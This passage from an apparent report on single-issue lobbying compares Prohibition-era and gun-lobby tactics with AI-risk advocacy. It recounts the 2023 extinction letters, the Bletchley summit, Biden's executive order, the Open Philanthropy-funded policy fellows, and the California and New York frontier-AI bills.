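Opponents of Prohibition also built single-issue groups, above all the Association Against the Prohibition Amendment. Ley and Clayton think its choice of procedure was critical. It persuaded Congress to send repeal to special state conventions instead of the state legislatures, where the League's method had worked so well. Voters elected the delegates on the question of repeal alone, which made the process much like a referendum, so a committed minority counted only for its share of the vote. The Depression was the final factor. Income tax receipts collapsed, which revived the revenue argument that had once protected alcohol. Utah's ratification completed the repeal in December 1933.

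### Why 2,000 voters can beat 70,000

The gun lobby has mostly tried to stop laws from passing, which is easier than getting them passed. *The Tyranny of the Single Minded* (Bouton, Conconi and colleagues, 2019) opens with the lobby's best-known success. After a gunman killed 20 children and six staff at Sandy Hook Elementary School in December 2012, polls found that 90 per cent of Americans supported wider background checks on gun buyers. The following April, an amendment to require them failed in the Senate with 54 votes. It needed 60, so the Senate's rules explain part of the gap between public opinion and the law. Congress did pass a more modest gun law in 2022.

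President Obama's explanation was that the opponents, though outnumbered, "make sure to stay focused on this one issue during election time". To see why that matters, suppose a candidate expects to win by 51,000 votes to 49,000. Seventy thousand of the 100,000 voters mildly favour a law, but only 350 of them would change their vote over it. Two thousand of the candidate's own voters oppose the law, and all of them would switch.

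If the candidate supports the law, the 2,000 switch to the opponent and the candidate loses by 49,000 to 51,000. Even if all 350 committed supporters of the law came over from the other side, the candidate would still lose by 1,300. If the candidate opposes the law, which 70,000 people support, at worst all 350 were the candidate's own voters and switch to the opponent. The candidate still wins by 1,300, with 50,650 votes to 49,350.

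Each switcher takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so 1,001 of them could overturn the lead. If they stayed at home instead, it would take more than 2,000. The threat also depends on the other candidate, since the 2,000 have no one to switch to if both candidates support the law. The majority could reverse the calculation without gaining any supporters if a little over 2,000 of its 70,000, or about 3 per cent, were willing to switch.

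### How senators vote as elections approach

Bouton and colleagues built a model along these lines. A politician serves a two-period term, votes on the issue in each period, and then faces an election. The politician wants to stay in office but also has views on the policy. Most voters will decide on other grounds, so only the minority who care intensely about the issue can punish the politician over it.

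A politician who disagrees with the minority can then act on their own view early in the term and give way as the election approaches. This happens only if the minority is medium-sized, because politicians ignore a very small one and obey a very large one throughout the term. Politicians should not change course if they are retiring or hold a safe seat, or if there are equally strong minorities on both sides of the issue.

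The US Senate is a good place to test this because only a third of its members face election every two years, so on any given bill some senators are close to an election and others are years away. Bouton and colleagues compared them on gun bills between 1994 and 2012. Democrats in the final third of a six-year term were 7.0 to 8.5 percentage points more likely to vote pro-gun than other Democrats. When the researchers compared each senator's own votes over time, the difference was about 10 points. Republicans, who mostly agreed with the gun lobby anyway, did not change how they voted as elections approached.

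On environmental bills, where the intense minority is pro-environment, Republicans moved towards it by 1.3 to 2.2 points and Democrats did not move. On abortion, which has committed voters on both sides, neither party moved. Retiring senators and those in the safest seats did not shift on guns or the environment. Democrats moved most on guns in states with a moderate number of subscriptions to gun magazines, as the model predicts.

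The overall pattern is more convincing than any single estimate. The gun estimates have a margin of error of seven to nine points either way, so the true effect could be near zero or twice the estimate. The estimates for retiring senators are so imprecise that the lack of a shift among these senators is weak evidence by itself.

The effect is also modest. If the Senate has 50 Democrats, about 17 are in the last two years of a term, and a shift of 7 to 10 points among them changes one or two votes on a typical bill. That would not have been enough to pass the background-check amendment. The difference between the parties was far larger, with Republicans about 42 points more likely than Democrats to vote pro-gun. But the method detects only senators whose voting changes during their term. It misses any who fear the gun lobby enough to side with it for all six years, so the lobby's total influence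 could be considerably greater.

### How the NRA built its bloc

The political scientist Matthew Lacombe argues in Good Authority's *This is how the NRA politically weaponized its membership* (2017) that the National Rifle Association (NRA) helped create these voters by spending decades turning gun ownership into a social identity, meaning a group that people feel they belong to and want to defend. The NRA is the largest American gun-rights group and had about 4 million members in 2012.

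Lacombe read more than 900 issues of the NRA's magazine, *American Rifleman*, published from 1930 to 2008, including 422 editorials on gun control, according to the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research. The editorials described gun owners as law-abiding, patriotic and self-reliant, and contrasted them with politicians, journalists and lawyers. Nearly three-quarters presented gun regulation as an attack on that kind of person. The editorials focused less on whether gun control reduces crime. One editorial, described in Columbia Journalism Review, called supporters of a bill on gun shows "our enemies" and ended with a request for readers to contact their members of Congress.

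Lacombe then looked at more than 3,200 letters about guns in four newspapers over the same period. Nearly two-thirds of the pro-gun letters used the language of identity, and their themes changed as the editorials changed. Far fewer than half of the letters in favour of gun control used such language, and those that did mostly cast the NRA as a villain. Supporters of gun control had little sense of belonging to a group, although they shared an opinion.

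It is hard to know how much of this the NRA created. People who already felt strongly about guns were more likely to join, and editors and letter writers may both have been responding to the same events. A survey study by Lacombe and Howat gives some further support for the NRA's influence, though it too is correlational. It found that contact with the NRA predicted a stronger gun-owner identity, and that people with a stronger identity were more willing to act against gun laws, whether or not they owned a gun. The NRA also runs training and shooting programmes that draw more than a million participants a year. These provide the private benefits that Olson thought large groups need, and they give the NRA regular contact with people who didn't come for the politics.

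The gun lobby may now get from party loyalty much of the influence it once got from its voting bloc. Lacombe (2021), in *Firepower*, describes a later phase in which the NRA aligned itself with the Republican Party. *Are Politicians Responsive to Mass Shootings?* (2025) finds no detectable change in state legislators' positions on guns after 53 mass shootings, even when the shooting was in or near their own district. One California legislator said that party leaders had threatened a penalty of a million dollars per tweet for breaking with the party line. Where party discipline is that strong, a single-issue group may gain more by winning over one party than by shifting its support between two, but its influence then depends on that party holding power.

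### Could AI-risk campaigners do the same?

AI-risk campaigners' position is closer to the League's than to the NRA's, because they want new laws. Among the results for senators, the effect of about 2 points on environmental issues is probably the closest comparison, since environmentalists also want rules that impose costs on industry for everyone's benefit.

Wheeler's question had a yes-or-no answer that anyone could check against the record. AI-risk campaigners have not agreed on such a question. Stop AI wants a permanent ban and PauseAI an international halt, while others would accept compulsory testing before release. A candidate can promise "guardrails" without committing to any of these. Nick Penniman, who founded the political reform group Issue One, caricatured the industry's message as "You can regulate us, set rules for us, but don't really" (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes.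 Voters still wanted a crackdown*). A campaign would do better to ask every candidate whether they support one specific bill.

Close races are easier to find. The parties have also not yet divided over AI as they have over guns. In the local votes on data centres in November 2026, the Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas. The politics of alcohol were similar in 1917, when a bloc could credibly threaten either party. The parties could divide over AI quickly if one of them adopts the cause.

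The League worked for 20 years before it asked for a constitutional amendment, and it had thousands of churches where it could recruit, raise money and hand out voting instructions. The NRA had its magazine and shooting ranges. AI-risk groups are mostly a few years old and have nothing comparable. Many of their members also expect the decisive period to come soon, which would leave little time to build an organisation that could defend a law after it passes.

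The opponents of AI-risk voters have money but perhaps not many voters. Leading the Future, a political network backed by technology investors and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman, started in 2025 with about $100 million and supported candidates in both parties. The gun research may be a poor guide here, because Bouton and colleagues could disregard money when groups spent so little on the three issues they studied. Lobbying on guns, for instance, cost about 2 per cent as much as lobbying on finance or health. A candidate who sides with AI-risk voters may gain a few hundred votes and lose thousands to an opposing advertising campaign. The brewers who fought the Anti-Saloon League also had money and lost, but they were divided and slow to see the danger.

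Compared with these two lobbies, AI-risk campaigners most lack voters whom a politician can count. After the 2026 midterms, the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked people what had driven their vote, and AI came last at 1 per cent, Mills reports. An AP-NORC survey before the election also put living costs well ahead of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). Cygnal's figure covers AI as a whole, including jobs and data centres, so the share who voted on catastrophic risk alone was presumably smaller.

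A figure of 1 per cent does not rule out influence. Fewer than 2 per cent of Americans named guns as the country's most important problem in Gallup's 2017 surveys, and senators still took notice, though the two figures are only roughly comparable because the questions differ. In the invented race above, 1 per cent is 1,000 people, just enough to tie the race if all of them deserted the leading candidate. But if a fifth of them were voting on catastrophic risk, and half of those would cross party lines, only 100 would desert the candidate.

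Politicians also have to know that such voters exist. Before the midterms, *Newsweek* published a scorecard of lawmakers' positions on AI, a tool the League also used, but a scorecard worries politicians only if they know that some voters follow it. A national poll can't identify a few hundred such voters in one district, so campaigners could instead collect a list of constituents who have pledged to switch their vote over a named bill. They could do this in a handful of close districts without first changing national opinion.

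## The 2023 extinction warnings and the advisers in government

In 2023 AI-risk campaigners got much of what they wanted without an identifiable bloc of voters behind them. Between March and November, a few hundred researchers, donors and officials helped bring about an international summit on AI safety, a British institute for testing AI models and a long American executive order on AI. They used an insider strategy, seeking influence through experts, staff posts and private briefings instead of public pressure. Their timing was also lucky, because OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022 and governments with little expertise of their own suddenly needed advice.

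### Two open letters

The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, published the first letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), on 22 March. The letter called on all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. It also called for new regulators, government tracking of large computing clusters, outside audits and liability for harm. More than 1,000 technologists and researchers, including Elon Musk and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, signed it that month, and the total later passed 31,000.

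No company paused, and Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, concluded that the letter "ultimately did nothing to slow AI's momentum". But *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British policy, reports that the Conservative MP Damian Collins cited the letter in the House of Commons when he argued that companies should have to show that their systems are safe. The history comes from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which belongs to the network of AI-risk groups. One signatory, the British technology investor Ian Hogarth, was running the government's AI taskforce by the summer.

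On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published the second letter, a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

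Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, that the statement was short so that experts who disagreed about remedies could all sign it, and because a list of 30 interventions would have diluted the message. His group first showed the sentence to a few prominent researchers, including Hinton, and it then passed to employees of the big AI companies, few of whom had signed the pause letter. The Center for AI Safety's method was almost the reverse of Wayne Wheeler's, since the center asked for no specific commitment and got more powerful signatories as a result.

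Those names mattered because they helped with agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems officials discuss rather than what they decide. A minister can rarely judge a technical argument about AI but can see who is making it. If Hinton and three company chiefs say their own field could kill everyone, a minister who ignores them and turns out to be wrong will have no excuse. So the minister holds a meeting or sets up a taskforce. But if the warning doesn't include a proposal, the minister is free to choose the response.

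Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, shared the statement online and wrote that the government was "looking very carefully at this". The Center for AI Safety also pointed to a change in Washington. A few months earlier, the White House press secretary had laughed at a question about extinction, and now a new federal research plan called for work on "existential risk". But the White House had published that plan a week before the statement, so it is better evidence of a general change of mood than of the statement's effect.

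### Who proposed the Bletchley summit?

In May 2023, Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic at 10 Downing Street. Ritchie and colleagues write that the three discussed the severity of existential risk and argued that Britain could lead an international summit. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), citing two people with knowledge of the meeting, instead reports that Sunak surprised the visitors by raising the risks himself, asked why they had signed the extinction statement, and invited them to a summit that Britain was already planning.

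TIME's chronology is doubtful because it places the meeting about three weeks before Sunak's speech on 12 June, and so roughly a week before the statement became public. Sunak may have seen the statement early, or TIME's sources may have merged two conversations. It is therefore unclear whether the company chiefs persuaded Sunak to hold the summit or he recruited them. In 2018, a House of Lords committee had already suggested a global summit in London, though on the ethics of AI and with little interest in superintelligence.

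In spring 2023 the government set aside £100 million for a taskforce to help Britain build and adopt its own AI systems. Matt Clifford, who ran the start-up investor Entrepreneur First, helped design it, according to TIME. In June Sunak's government changed its focus to safety and put Hogarth in charge. Hogarth had recently written, "We are not powerless to slow down this race." AI-risk advocates therefore gained a budget that ministers had already approved for another purpose, which is much easier than persuading a finance ministry to provide new money. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, also proposed a public laboratory for AI safety at about the same time, as *Tony Blair Institute AI safety work* describes.

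The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Beforehand, Sunak pressed other governments to accept the words "catastrophic harm" (Milligan and Deutsch's *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI* (2023)). Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of the most advanced AI. They also commissioned a scientific report, which Bengio agreed to chair, and nine companies agreed to let governments test new models before release. A week later Clifford, who had led the negotiations, told MPs that in the summer the organisers would probably have been content just to put AI safety on the international agenda (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023)).

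Sunak then made the taskforce permanent as the AI Safety Institute. It could test a model only if the company agreed. British officials had at first asked for the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, but the companies refused. According to TIME, officials later admitted in private that asking had been a mistake, because they needed the companies' goodwill more than vice versa.

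The public had very little involvement in all this. In *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, Gill judged the summit a success that voters were unlikely to notice.

### The sources of Biden's order

President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. AI-risk campaigners cared most about Section 4.2, which used the Defense Production Act to make developers of the most powerful future models report their training runs and safety tests. The rest of the order covered many other issues, including fraud, discrimination, jobs and competition.

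Many people contributed to Biden's executive order on AI. Biden had put Bruce Reed, a deputy chief of staff, in charge of AI strategy, and early on Reed consulted Tristan Harris, a former Google employee best known for criticising social media (*The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*). Former president Obama asked companies, academics and civil-society groups for their views (ABC News, *Obama helped President Biden draft AI executive order*). The heads of the leading AI companies had also met Biden in May.

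The evidence of influence on the order is clearest for the RAND Corporation, a large think tank. Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, mainly for Section 4. The Senate Commerce Committee wrote in a hostile letter to RAND that the order contains all six policies that a senior RAND official had recommended to Congress. The drafts are direct evidence of RAND's involvement, but the overlap alone would prove little, since other people may have wanted the same policies. RAND's spokesperson said its staff had supplied initial recommendations for some provisions, and told Fox News that RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, had "no role" in crafting the order. Both statements could be true, because Matheny's staff could have written drafts without him.

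### Lobbying as free labour

In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006), the political scientist Richard Hall and the economist Alan Deardorff described lobbying as a gift of labour, whereas most people think of it as a way to buy votes or change minds. Legislators care about more issues than their staff have time for. Lobbyists choose legislators who already agree with them and supply research, draft bills and political intelligence, so that those legislators can do more of what they already wanted to do. This explains why lobbyists spend so much time with their allies, who don't need persuading.

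Suppose a senator's staff has 60 hours a week for technology and spends 50 on privacy and 10 on AI safety. A donor then pays for an AI specialist who works 40 hours a week. The senator can leave the other staff's hours as they are, which gives each issue 50 hours, or move their 10 AI safety hours to privacy, which gives privacy 60 and AI safety 40. Either way, AI safety gets at least four times as much work and privacy loses no hours, even though the senator's opinions have not changed.

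Offices like this are common in Washington, where few congressional staff have technical training. The method is cheap for a small group with money and expertise. It works best when an issue is new, because few legislators have firm opinions and no industry lobbyist has yet offered the same help. Hall and Deardorff's account fits less well if the helper also chooses the policy. An AI researcher told Politico, in remarks that Liberty Nation quotes, that RAND had gone from technical assistance to an "influence operation" by acting as the "initial recommender" of key provisions.

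### What Politico found

The best-known account of this method is Politico's October 2023 investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. It focused mainly on Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close ties to effective altruism, funded mostly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2022 Open Philanthropy had in effect created the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technology fellows in government and pays their salaries. A 1970 law allows nonprofits to do this.

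Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen fellows who worked in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Three senators were leading Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's work on AI legislation, and each had a Horizon fellow. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing system for advanced AI, also had a Horizon fellow, who had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows had worked at the Pentagon, the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security.

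| Recipient | Open Philanthropy's grants, as Politico reported them |
|---|---|
| Horizon fellowships | Nearly $3 million in 2022 |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank | $55 million before its launch in 2019, and $42 million in 2021 |
| RAND | $5.5 million for AI risk and $10 million for biosecurity, both in spring 2023 |
| Center for AI Safety | $5.2 million in late 2022 |
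| OpenAI | $30 million in 2017 |

Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme does not pursue particular policies, choose fellows for their beliefs about AI risk or send them to particular offices. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, said the foundation had played no active part in selecting or placing fellows. But Politico also found an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 that said the fellowship would consider people "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks" and included a line about valuing ideological diversity. RAND and CSET said donors do not influence their findings.

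The senators' offices said that senators make their own decisions. Some of their replies suggest that counting fellows overstates the network's influence on AI law. Senator Todd Young's fellow worked mainly on biotechnology, and the Senate Commerce Committee's fellow worked mostly on a law about computer chips and research. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was working on the licensing plan.

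A 2023 proposal for licensing advanced AI shows the method more plainly than the fellowships do. Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist whom Politico describes as a well-known effective altruist, wrote the detailed proposal in April, shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, and asked other recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND said this was because the draft was unfinished. The next month, Altman asked the Senate to require licensing, and that autumn Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley included it in their legislative framework. Nobody has shown whose version the senators drew on, and Congress did not pass the framework.

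David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of a congressional ethics office, objected mainly to the lack of disclosure. He compared Horizon to a pro-Israel lobby paying for foreign-policy staff through a foundation that seemed independent. Other donors had done much the same. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) describes how Eric Schmidt's philanthropy indirectly paid staff in the White House science office. Schmidt is a former head of Google with large investments in AI.

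### Present harms and company profits

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had co-written the White House's earlier *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, told Politico that the network's focus on catastrophe would make Congress miss its chance to deal with bias, misinformation and other harms that AI already causes. He expected Congress to take up AI once and then lose interest. His argument holds if hearings, floor time and the attention of party leaders are scarce, because one issue can then gain only at the expense of another. If the shortage is of staff time instead, Hall and Deardorff's model implies that free labour for one issue leaves more staff time for the rest.

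The evidence from 2023 mostly favours the network's defenders. Biden's order dealt with present harms at length, and Williams (2023), in *Summary*, written for the privacy group EPIC, welcomed its measures on personal data. At Bletchley the delegates discussed bias and election interference, and Clifford told MPs that he counted bias as a safety risk. Congress passed no major law on either kind of harm, so it is hard to say that one displaced the other there. (Whether talk of extinction distracts the public is a separate question, which survey experiments have tested.)

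Critics also suspected that the network was helping the leading AI companies. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, said that a licensing system would entrench the few large companies able to cope with it. The network did have close personal connections to the companies. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, an Open Philanthropy officer sat on Anthropic's board, and another of the foundation's leaders was married to Anthropic's president. In Britain, The Citizens' *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023) pointed out that two DeepMind founders had invested in Clifford's company. Sunak became a paid adviser to Anthropic two years later, according to ACOBA's *Business Appointment Application* (2025), but that is weak evidence of his motives in 2023.

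Levine replied that rules for the most powerful models would burden the richest companies and spare their smaller rivals. This fairly describes the reporting duty in Biden's order, which applied only to systems more advanced than any then in existence. It is a weaker defence of licensing, which could stop a newcomer from building the most powerful models. The companies disagreed about licensing, which Altman supported and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark opposed. Moskovitz promised to give away any profit from Anthropic, and in 2025 he moved his stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity (Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*).

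### Did donors manufacture the concern?

Some critics go further and say that the money created the fear of AI catastrophe. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, has traced the funding of dozens of AI-risk organisations to a few effective-altruist billionaires and argues that they inflated a fringe belief. The investor Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's "Baptists and bootleggers" to AI in a 2023 essay and added that many of the apparent Baptists were paid to be pessimists. David Sacks, until recently President Trump's chief adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of spreading fear to win rules that would hurt start-ups.

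The history does not support the strongest version of this charge. Stephen Hawking and the philosopher Nick Bostrom were warning about superintelligent AI in 2014, years before most of these grants. Hinton did not need a foundation's money, and he gave up a job at Google to speak freely. He said he had changed his mind because AI was improving much faster than he had expected.

It is easier to defend the more modest claim that donors gave an existing concern far more paid staff than other worries about AI had. The Center for AI Safety received its $5.2 million about half a year before it published the statement, and without Open Philanthropy there would probably have been no Horizon fellows. Raji said the civil-rights groups trying to build a rival network were outgunned.

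The network claimed to speak for experts and mentioned the public only in passing, as when the Center for AI Safety's press release cited a poll. "Astroturfing", which means presenting a campaign organised by funders as spontaneous public opinion, is therefore mostly the wrong word for this. Andreessen and Sacks also have their own interests. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) questions the sincerity of corporate complaints about regulatory capture, citing Andreessen's among others. Andreessen's firm has since helped fund Leading the Future, the industry's election network.

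### How the network compared with industry

Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy about how companies influence American rules for general-purpose AI. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting and 13 mentioned direct advocacy to legislators. Ten described companies steering academic research, and nine described them controlling what information officials receive. The AI-risk network used much the same methods, except for controlling what officials are told. The counts do not measure how well the methods worked, and the interviews covered only industry, so they cannot show whether companies or the network had more influence.

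*The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) reports that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022. Excluding OpenAI, the grants in the table come to about $120 million over roughly five years, or $24 million a year. The comparison is rough because neither figure is purely about AI safety. The companies also lobby on tax and competition, and CSET also studies subjects such as Chinese technology and computer chips. Still, the network's annual funding was about a third of the companies' lobbying spending, which is a lot for a side that Olson's theory predicts will be almost absent. The network was probably ahead of the companies on staff placements, and a critic in Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley* called the money for AI fellows "overwhelmingly lopsided".

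That lead was brief. Wei and colleagues report that the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120 per cent in 2023, and that industry hired 85 per cent of them. Politico's *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* describes how IBM and Meta led a campaign against strict rules, with help from Nvidia and Andreessen's firm. Representative Ted Lieu, who had said in 2023 that advanced AI "freaked" him out, now wanted to know exactly what threat a law would stop.

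### What lasted

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, within hours of returning to office. The 2024 Republican platform had promised this, and there is no sign that the promise lost the party votes. The government kept the American counterpart of the British institute but dropped "safety" from its name that June.

The British institute survived a change of government. In February 2025 Labour ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, although Sunak's government had given it work on bias and the manipulation of public opinion, as Fortune (2025) noted. The institute therefore lost some of its work on present harms but kept its work on catastrophic risks, which gives the critics of 2023 a better example than any they had then. Hogarth remains its chair, according to AISI, and it still tests the leading companies'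 newest models. CEPA's *Britain sets AI safety standards* points out that the institute cannot impose decisions.

The summits have continued too, in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, with Geneva to follow in 2027, but no host since Bletchley has put "safety" in the title. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* expresses doubt that the summits can still play the role their founders intended.

The European Union was already writing its AI Act when the two letters appeared, so they could have influenced at most some late additions. Legislators added special duties for general-purpose models that could pose "systemic risk", at first defined as those trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. The EU has since postponed other parts of the Act, mainly the rules for "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants, but the duties on powerful models went ahead. In August 2026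 the European Commission gained the power to inspect those models and fine their makers (The Next Web, "The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%", August 2026).

Public support might not have saved Biden's order, because a president can revoke any predecessor's order. On the day he revoked it, Trump also began withdrawing from the Paris climate agreement, which had a large popular movement behind it. Public support might have mattered more earlier, by pushing Congress to pass a statute that Trump could not have revoked alone. The British institute has lasted with no more public support than the order had, probably because security officials find it useful and companies lose little by cooperating.

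The lack of public pressure seems to have mattered most where a government had to impose costs on companies. After Bletchley, Labour's technology spokesman, Peter Kyle, mocked Sunak as an "inaction man" and called for binding rules. Labour put such rules in its 2024 manifesto, won the election and made Kyle the responsible minister. He soon said that Britain should approach the big technology companies with "a sense of humility" because they were outspending the British state on innovation. Ritchie and colleagues noted that the government had still not delivered the promised law a year after the election.

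## The fight over state AI laws in the United States

Congress showed little sign of regulating advanced AI, so American campaigners took their proposals to the states. In 2024 they got a demanding bill through California's legislature, but the governor vetoed it. In 2025 they won milder laws in California and New York. They also joined a much larger coalition that stopped Congress from banning the enforcement of state AI laws. Such a ban is a form of federal pre-emption, in which a national law or order stops states from making or enforcing their own rules.

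### California's SB 1047

The bill's author, Scott Wiener, was a Democratic state senator from San Francisco who had gone to gatherings where young researchers and activists discussed the future of AI. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 our side of the story*, a sympathetic blogger's account, describes a woman who explained AI risk to Wiener. She had not known that states had senators until someone asked her to do it, and she worked out her pitch on the way to his office.

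Outside groups can sponsor a bill in California, which usually means they help write it and lobby for it. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, a press release from Wiener's office, names three sponsors. One was the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 extinction statement. Another was Encode Justice, a youth group founded by teenagers. The third, Economic Security California Action, was a progressive group from outside the AI-risk network. It wanted a public computing cluster so that academics could train AI models without investors' money, and the bill included one, called CalCompute.

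SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and $100 million to train. It required developers to protect a model against theft, write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down completely before they began training it. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), also banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as a biological weapon that caused mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did $500 million of damage. The bill required an outside auditor to check each developer every year and allowed the state's attorney general to sue.

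Wiener had already made concessions. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), the bill in June still required "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe and created a state division to receive developers' certificates of compliance. The final version dropped the division and required only "reasonable care", a familiar standard in negligence law.

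The committee's analysis for legislators opened with a letter in which AI company employees warned of possible human extinction. But the sponsors didn't rely on that warning. Nathan Calvin, of the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, told KQED that people could support the bill without finding such scenarios plausible. Wiener and two of the three sponsors seem to have backed the bill because they feared catastrophe, but many of their allies had other reasons. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA, for example, was mainly worried about AI copying its members' voices and taking their jobs.

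### The industry campaign and the veto

Meta, Google and OpenAI opposed the bill. More than 130 start-up founders warned in a letter that its "vague language" could "kill California tech", according to Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024). Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, objected that a developer who shared a model openly could be liable for what other people did with it.

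Eight Californian Democrats in Congress also wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom, complaining that the bill focused on "hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored misinformation and deepfakes (Roll Call, *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill*, 2024).

The campaign changed few votes in the legislature. The state Senate had passed an early version 32 to 1, and passed the final one 29 to 9. But the bill still needed Newsom's signature, and opponents had hired lobbying firms with ties to him, according to *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024). Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* reports that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz hired one of Newsom's confidants. The investor Ron Conway, who had given $200,000 to help Newsom survive a recall election in 2021, reportedly lobbied against the bill too.

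The sponsors of SB 1047 counted more than 4,000 calls to the governor's office in September and 7,000 signatures on a petition, according to *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. An override required two-thirds of each house, or 27 senators and 54 members of the Assembly. The bill had won 29 votes in the Senate but, by Astral Codex Ten's count, only 49 in the Assembly. California's legislature has not overridden a governor in more than 40 years.

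In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) argued that the bill could create a "false sense of security" because it covered only the largest models and ignored whether a system was used in a risky setting. The blog Astral Codex Ten found this implausible, since hardly anyone on either side wanted stricter rules for small models. Newsom's later conduct supports the blog's view, because a year after the veto he signed a law with the same two limits.

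Newsom's actual reasons for vetoing the bill are harder to establish. The evidence that donors influenced him is circumstantial, and California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, which would give a governor reason for caution even if he owed donors nothing. Newsom could not run for governor again, so a bloc of Californian voters had little leverage over him. He also signed 17 other AI bills, on subjects such as deepfakes and labelling, so he could reject the bill on catastrophic risk and still present himself as tough on AI.

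Astral Codex Ten uses share prices to argue that the bill would have done the industry little harm. The day before the veto, prediction markets gave the bill a 33 per cent chance of becoming law, so the veto should have raised AI companies' shares by about a third of the value the law would have taken off them. Four large AI stocks rose by 0.5 per cent on average, the same as the Nasdaq. This is good evidence that the law would not have been a disaster for those firms, but it can't rule out a moderate cost. If the law would have taken 1 per cent off their value, the veto would have raised their shares by only a third of 1 per cent, which is easy to miss in a day's trading.

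### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to propose rules for advanced AI. Wiener based his next bill, SB 53, on their report. The Secure AI Project, a newer AI-risk group, replaced the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm as a sponsor, and Anthropic supported the bill.

SB 53 mainly requires disclosure. The largest developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, meaning risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of damage in one incident. They must follow their framework, but the law sets no safety standard for it to meet. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists a dozen changes that Wiener made to satisfy opponents. He dropped independent audits, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and removed contractors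 from the whistleblower protections. The Assembly passed the amended bill 45 to 7, and Newsom signed it in September 2025.

New York's legislature had passed a stronger bill that June, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Its author in the Assembly was Alex Bores, who later ran for Congress. The bill banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

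Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She agreed to sign it in December 2025 only if legislators promised to amend it afterwards. In March 2026 she signed the amendments, which repealed and replaced the original text. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

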